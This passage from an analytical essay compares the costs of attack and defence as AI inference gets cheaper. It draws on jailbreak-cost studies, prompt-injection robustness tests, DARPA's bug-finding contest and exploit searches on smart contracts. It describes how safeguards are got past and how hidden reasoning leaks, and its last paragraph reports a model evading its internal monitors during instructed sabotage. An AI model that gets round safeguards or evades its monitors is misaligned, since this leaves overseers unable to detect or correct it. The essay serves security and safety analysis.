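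The list of possible attacks also has to be finite and fixed. Developers make new attacks possible when they let a model read longer inputs or use new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list keeps growing, a defender can repair each attack eventually but always have others open. Faster repair then limits how long a successful attacker keeps access, even if it doesn't prevent the break-in.

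### Choosing where to strike

For some targets, a single success can cause serious damage. If the expected number of successes in a year is 0.1, the chance of at least one is roughly 10%. A 13-fold fall in price raises that chance to about 30% with an exponent of 0.5 and lowers it to about 3% with an exponent of 1.5.

The attacker can also look for the weakest point. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who uses AI both to make attacks stronger and to make the defender's tools less effective, for example by finding ways to avoid detection. With q as the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, h as the increase in the attacker's strength, and e as the strength of the defence after any such erosion:

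chance of a breach = qh / (qh + (1 − q)(1 + e))

Suppose q is 10% and e is 9, which gives a breach chance of 1.1%. If AI doubles the attacker's strength, the chance rises to 2.2%. If it also halves the strength of the defence, the chance rises to 3.9%. A defender who has invested more can lose more when AI weakens the defence, so defensive spending gives attackers a reason to invest too.

If the defender has to spread the same effort evenly over ten systems, e falls to 0.9 on each, and the chance of breaching any one of them is 5.5% even if the attacker doesn't use AI. Bono finds that the number of systems no longer matters if whatever the defender learns from an attack on one system applies fully to detecting attacks on the others. For systems within one company, this mostly requires combining their data. Separate companies would have to share information about attacks, and each has too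 little reason to do so because much of the benefit goes to others.

Bono also argues that defenders could reduce the attacker's advantage, but not remove it, by using AI to attack their own systems first. An attacker can use a weakness as soon as they find it, while a defender has to fix it without breaking anything else or taking the system offline.

### More investment on both sides

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more. Their main example concerning software is the zero-day, a vulnerability that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random. The expected number of zero-days is:

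A × (N − D) / N

When the attacker and defender each find only a few of a system's vulnerabilities, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Few are left for the attacker once the defender has found nearly all of them. The table shows what happens in a system with 100 vulnerabilities if each side can find 13 times as many as before.

| Each side finds | Zero-days | Each side finds after a 13-fold increase | Zero-days |
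|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 65 | 22.8 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 91 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | All 100 | 0 |

The effect of a given fall in price depends on how many vulnerabilities both sides had already found. In the earlier model, the exponent is below 1 until the defender has found half of all vulnerabilities, and above 1 after that.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar models, they will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, which helps the defender. Similarity between models limits an ensemble of monitors, but it could therefore be useful in a search for bugs.

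The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. It would fail the second if each interceptor had an 80% chance of stopping its missile. On average, 20 of 100 missiles would then get through 100 interceptors, and 260 of 1,300 would get through 1,300. Finding and fixing bugs in a stable program is more like the zero-day example. A monitor that always misses the same share of attempts is more like missile defence, since the number of successful attempts grows in proportion to the number made.

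In biology, a defender may not be able to repair a weakness at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

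Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that this kind of theory assumes defenders will invest. Many companies run old software and have few security staff. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that these companies have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce. If AI takes over the skilled work, attackers can go after companies that were previously not worth attacking. In the illustrative model, if a company doesn't increase its defensive effort, a 13-fold fall in price means 13 times as many successful attacks.

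*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* responds to this sort of prediction by arguing that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but bodyguards changed their methods too. The argument is more plausible for a president's guards than for the companies that Murphy and Stone describe, which tend to raise their security spending only after a successful attack.

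### Spending more or having a better model

People still disagree about how close defenders are to finding most vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that a defender has to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. The essay relies on UK government tests in April 2026, in which models kept making progress up to the largest token budgets tested. It also argues that cheaper inference doesn't change the contest much, because an attacker will spend up to the market value of an exploit whatever tokens cost.

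A programmer who writes as antirez disagrees. He argues that repeated runs of the same model eventually stop producing new ideas about a piece of code, and the model's ability then limits what it can find. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several harmless-looking flaws combine. He thinks a weaker model would never understand this bug, however many tokens it used, though it might report a problem there by luck. This fits the evidence from repeated sampling that a model still can't solve some problems after many attempts.

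If antirez is right, defenders benefit most from getting the best models first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to makers of critical software so that they could strengthen their systems. But using a model early costs more. At Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, a search that costs $100,000 when a model comes out would cost about $28,000 six months later.

### Open models

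Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no company can ban them or watch what they do. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because frontier models are also quickly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

This argument is strongest for commercial competition, since customers have less reason to choose an open model if an equally capable closed one costs less. It is weaker for security. Cheap closed models would draw some attackers to services where companies can detect them, but others may be willing to pay more for an open model to avoid detection. The main security benefit is that defenders can buy more checking.

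Open models have been getting cheaper too. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that their prices fell less steeply than prices overall, which supports Tabarrok, but the difference was small on science questions in the data from Gundlach and colleagues. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. OpenAI has since cut the prices of its small models sharply, so DeepSeek V4 may have lost that lead, but attackers who use open models clearly don't have to pay last year's prices.

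Defenders therefore depend more on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, and warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

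The lag still makes a large difference against difficult targets. When British and American government testers asked models to develop exploits, leading US models fully succeeded on 20 of 41 tasks and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the testers also judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A lag of a few months at the frontier does little to protect such companies, which are the kind Murphy and Stone worry about.

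Open models also help defenders. The same article reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents.

Defenders benefit from the lag in open models only if they find a vulnerability, repair it and get users to install the repair before those models catch up. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

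## What do published costs of attack and defence show?

Few studies measure how quickly an attacker's chance of success falls as the defender spends more. Most report one side's costs while the other side's effort stays fixed. They also measure different costs. An attempt can cost very little while a success costs a lot, and neither figure gives the cost of protecting a whole system. The evidence comes from attacks on the safeguards of AI models and from the search for flaws in ordinary software, two fields that are best considered separately.

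### Extra reasoning as a defence

An operator can try to protect a model from attacks by paying for the extra tokens it uses when it reasons for longer before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning done by two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models to resist the attacks they tested.

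In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore text that an attacker had inserted. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Extra reasoning also reduced their success rate to zero in most settings where the model answered questions from a web page containing planted instructions.

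Results were mixed for requests for harmful information. Extra reasoning made the model more resistant to a fixed collection of known attacks, but an automated attacker that adapted to the model's answers succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear rules. Even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy, especially if the information also had innocent uses. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think, though extra time does not make a vague law clearer.

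They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers took prompts that had succeeded at one level and tried them at the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

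OpenAI paid for both sides of this test, and the results are reported in attempts rather than dollars. In ordinary use, the operator would pay for extra reasoning in every conversation, including harmless ones. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning to each. At GPT-6.1 Sol's output price, this would cost $500,000 a day, or about $38,000 after a 13-fold price fall. The extra reasoning also improves answers, but an operator who wants only the protection could avoid most of the cost by adding reasoning just to conversations that a cheap classifier flags as suspicious.

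### Later tests of the claim

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 smaller open models, varying their reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, as in OpenAI's tests.

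These gains are small for the amount of extra reasoning. QwQ-32B's failure rate on planted instructions fell from 65% to 25%, a factor of 2.6, while its reasoning budget grew 160-fold. In the illustrative model of attack and defence, this gives an exponent of about 0.19, far below the value of 1 at which cheaper inference stops helping the attacker. If prices fell 13-fold and both sides spent the same amount as before, there would be about eight times as many successful attacks. This estimate is rough because it uses only the two ends of the range of reasoning budgets and a fixed set of attacks. In OpenAI's maths tests, where the attack success rate fell towards zero, the exponent must have been higher over at least part of the range.

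Longer reasoning can also do harm if attackers are able to read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained anything an attacker wanted, whatever the final answer was. For planted instructions, the share of one DeepSeek model's reasoning that passed this check fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something, the chance that L tokens reveal something is at least:

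1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, this gives 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk is greatest when the attacker wants information, such as a password, because the information may appear in the reasoning even if the model leaves it out of the answer. A company can reduce the risk by showing the reasoning to its monitors but not to users, although the researchers found that hidden reasoning can still leak or trigger tool calls. People who run open-weight models can always read the reasoning.

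*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are uneven because extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On this account, models that are already robust gain the most. If so, a developer could make extra reasoning more effective by first training the model on some examples of attacks.

Training against an automated attacker has since produced much larger gains than those Wu and colleagues measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks' success rate therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attackers also made 13 times as many attempts, they would have about 0.7 times as many successes as before.

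The improvement was smaller on a set of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about fivefold, which would not make up for 13 times as many attempts. Both comparisons assume that real attackers succeed as often as OpenAI's tests did, which may not be true. Some of the system card's other test prompts were designed to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so they tend to make the newest model look better.

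### How long safeguards hold against experts

Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse, filtering its input and output, and banning users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them by having experts look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons, the experts got past the older model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known technique. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new technique.

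At $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $17 for the first model and over $700 for the second. AISI's staff did this work, while the developers paid for the safeguards. The figures show what an expert would need to spend to succeed, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the safeguards it measured make misuse slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

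A more recent test, in spring 2026, concerned cyberattacks instead of biology. According to The Decoder, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Because the model and the kind of misuse both differed from those in the earlier tests, this result does not show whether safeguards have become stronger.

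The same model can be well protected in one area and poorly protected in another. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards, said one model's safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed progress to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. AISI's data support this, since differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

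Lower prices for capable models therefore do not automatically bring better safeguards, which developers still have to pay to build and test. Even that may not be enough for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

### Attackers can choose the weakest model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test in which researchers sent several hundred thousand automated prompts to four models. They estimated how many dollars an attacker using their tools would spend to find one technique that defeated safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

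A universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every area tested, cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5, and a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Defeating Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

An attacker who can choose among models will pay the lowest of these prices. If all four could help with the same attack, raising the cost for Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 would not affect an attacker who could use Grok 4.5 for $58. Strong safeguards matter most for abilities that only the best-defended models have. AISI argues that such safeguards can delay wider access to a dangerous ability and so give others time to prepare.

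These estimates are for an attacker who does little to improve the tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Experts may also be able to find weaknesses for much less than $14,000. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $600 at $100 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol was a newer model, so either its safeguards were stronger or the automated tools were less effective than AISI's experts.

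If model calls account for most of FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate, a 13-fold fall in their price would reduce it to about $1,100, unless the safeguards also improved. Human experts' time would not get cheaper in the same way, although models may take over more of their work.

The defender's spending can be much larger than any of these sums. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in equivalents of the older A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 per hour, that would cost $700,000, or 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. But a jailbreak that OpenAI finds and blocks stops working for every attacker. If each attacker had to spend $14,000 on an independent search, 50 of them would together spend as much as OpenAI.

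OpenAI also has continuing costs. It said it would keep searching for jailbreaks after GPT-5.6's release, and it also pays for classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, "with significant compute cost". Unlike the cost of a search before release, monitoring costs grow with traffic.

Safeguards still differed between developers in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks from public competitions, puts the chance of a single attempt getting past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards at 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. The chemical misuse figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. Success rises with repeated attempts, so these rates understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

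### What it costs to find flaws in software

Defenders can often look for flaws in software before anyone can attack it. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA completed its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, describes the contest as the largest of its kind to date.

For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

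DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from Trail of Bits, which came second, specifies that this is the cost per successful task. A success could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle linking several of these, so finding and fixing one flaw could count as several successes.

The figure of $152 per success probably does not include all the computing. The slides put total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the total would imply about 2,360 successes, but there would have been only 1,323 even if all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws. The spending on language models alone would imply a more plausible 540 successes, at a full cost of about $665 each.

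The full $359,000 works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws the teams found, including the real ones. Several teams found the same flaws, which raises this average. The final had 53 code challenges, so the average team spent about $970 on each, which is the closest figure to the cost of checking one system. None of these amounts includes two years of engineers' work.

A 13-fold fall in model prices would have cut spending on language models from $82,000 to about $6,000, but total spending by only 21%, because teams spent another $277,000 on other computing. To save more, teams would have to replace some of that computing with model calls.

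A lack of money for models does not seem to have limited the teams. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, for a total of $1.05 million, although the teams also used credits to develop their systems. All seven teams had access to models from the same three companies. They competed to find and repair flaws, and nobody was trying to exploit those flaws first, so the contest measured the cost of defence without an active attacker.

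### When attackers search the same code

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, so the cost of finding a flaw in one can be compared with the amount an attacker could steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a 2025 study published by Anthropic, ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They tested attacks only on simulated copies of the blockchain.

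The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable contracts, at an average cost of $1,738 each. Each exploit would have earned an average of $1,847, leaving an average profit of $109. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same number of new flaws, but the researchers based their cost figures on GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run.

The owner of a single contract could have run the same check for $1.22, while the attacker had to check many sound contracts to find a vulnerable one. But most owners would have paid to check a contract that was sound. The possible loss averaged $1.30 per contract across all 2,849, so checking them all would have cost almost as much as it could have saved. If the price fell 13-fold, a check would cost about 9 cents and be clearly worthwhile, provided owners could fix what it found.

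The lower price would also help an attacker who searched first. The cost per vulnerable contract would drop from $1,738 to about $134, and the average profit would rise from $109 to about $1,700, so contracts holding only a few hundred dollars would become worth attacking. Whether attackers or owners benefited would depend on whether owners checked their contracts before putting money in them.

Two flaws are too few to estimate profits reliably. In tests on contracts that real attackers had exploited, models developed working exploits for 19 flaws that became known after the models' training data ended. Two of those 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money at risk. The money taken from one large contract can therefore cover the cost of thousands of failed searches.

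Better models can reduce the cost of an attack even when token prices do not change. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. An attacker with the same token budget could therefore produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. By improving the tools and instructions it gave a model, AISI reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with 13% of the tokens its earlier set-up needed. Defenders can use similar improvements to find flaws in their own code.

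### Capabilities in 2026

The models tested in these cost studies are now old. In February 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

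AISI also found that larger token budgets raised success rates in cyber tests, so tests with small budgets can underestimate what an attacker could do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how Astra found an unknown flaw in the then-latest release of a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that could run code on the server.

Newer models can also repair most of the flaws in *CWE-bench* if they get several attempts. But without the cost of each success, these results do not show whether the cost of finding flaws or of fixing them has fallen faster.

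OpenAI said its tests suggested that GPT-5.6, released in June, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It thought this favoured defenders, but warned that the advantage might shrink. About ten weeks later, the company released Astra. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new attacks on its own.

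### Why repairs take longer than finding flaws

The teams in DARPA's final took an average of only 45 minutes to submit a patch, but a patch protects no one until the software's maintainers accept it and users install it. Most businesses in the UK government survey cited earlier had no policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If an update takes two weeks to reach users, submitting the patch instantly would shorten their exposure by only about 0.2%.

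Human review can also cost more than producing the patch. DARPA reports a cost of $152 per successful task, which would pay for just over an hour and a half of an engineer's review time at $100 an hour. If model prices fell 13-fold, the model calls for a task would cost about $12, but the engineer's time would cost the same. Poor patches would add to the review work, and good tests could reduce it by ruling out patches that break other parts of the program.

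Repair also lagged behind discovery in the contest. The teams' systems produced patches for 80% of the planted flaws they found and for 11 of the 18 real ones. Trail of Bits lists 12 of the real flaws in Java code and 6 in C, and all 11 patches were for Java. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. These numbers are small, but they show that automatic search can add to the list of unrepaired flaws even when the systems are also designed to fix them.

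The smart contract study describes a delay that spending on inference would not have prevented. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of one vulnerable contract and received no reply. An independent security researcher recovered the money at risk and returned it to its owners. For the other contract, the team could not find a way to contact the developer. Four days later, a real attacker exploited the same flaw and took about $1,000.

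Slow repairs also limit what defenders can publish. Irregular is withholding technical details of the flaws it found with Astra because some of those flaws may still exist in systems people use.

### Comparing the two fields

The table lists the main measurements. An attempt is one try against a system, and a success may require many attempts. None of the amounts includes the full cost of developing the models.

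| Source | Result | What it measures | Who paid | Models on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues | 11.0 to 22.6, with more reasoning | Attempts per success | OpenAI paid for both sides | People attacked o1-preview |
| Wu and colleagues | 35% to 75% resisted, with 160 times the reasoning | Rate per attempt | Researchers ran both sides | Fixed attacks against QwQ-32B |
| OpenAI | 96.23% to 99.79% resisted | Rate per attempt | OpenAI paid for both sides | Automated attacker against OpenAI's models |
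| Gray Swan | 1.4% to 6.2% succeeded | Rate per attempt | Gray Swan ran the tests, developers built the safeguards | Attacks from public competitions against each model |
| AISI | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Expert time per universal jailbreak | AISI supplied the labour, developers built the safeguards | Experts attacked two models |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | $58 to over $14,000 | Estimated cost per universal jailbreak | FAR.AI ran the tests, developers built the safeguards | Same attack tools against four models |
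| DARPA | About $152 | Cost per successful task | AI companies donated model credits | No attacker |
| Trail of Bits | About $970, calculated from the totals | Cost per team for each code challenge | AI companies donated model credits | No attacker |
| Xiao and colleagues | $1.22 | Cost per contract checked | Researchers acted as the attacker | Owners could use the same model |
| Xiao and colleagues | $1,738 | Cost per vulnerable contract found | Researchers acted as the attacker | Owners could use the same model |

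The evidence on AI safeguards suggests that defenders have the advantage when a developer controls access to the model and has invested heavily in protecting it. This is clearest for biological misuse, where the time experts needed to get past the safeguards rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Attackers seem to have the advantage when the kind of misuse has been neglected, the model is poorly protected or its weights are open.

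In software security, owners have the advantage if they can check and repair code before releasing it, because they know which system they need to protect and can remove a flaw before an attacker can use it. Attackers have the advantage when software is already in use and nobody maintains it, or when users are slow to install repairs. Cheaper inference helps attackers search more of these systems, while the delays in repairing them remain.

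These judgements rely on comparing separate studies, because none of the software studies varies both sides' budgets. DARPA's contest had no attacker, and Xiao and colleagues did not give the contracts' owners a budget for defence. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's simulated networks do not yet include active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. The success rates could be lower on a network whose owner was trying to stop the attack.

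Research on safeguards comes closer. Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's effort and the defender's reasoning together, but they measured effort in units such as attempts and inserted text, not money. Howe and colleagues, in the study discussed earlier, varied compute on both sides, but the defenders used theirs to train classifiers rather than to check each case. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists in multi-turn conversations as the attacker makes more attempts, but the model's defences stay the same.

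A direct test would give attackers and defenders the same models and try every combination of budgets, for example $100, $1,000 and $10,000 for each side. In software security, the defender's budget would also have to cover human review and the time to install patches. For a misaligned model, researchers would vary the number of sessions and the amount spent on monitoring each one. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Repeating those tests with several monitoring budgets would show how many of the missed cases more inference could catch.
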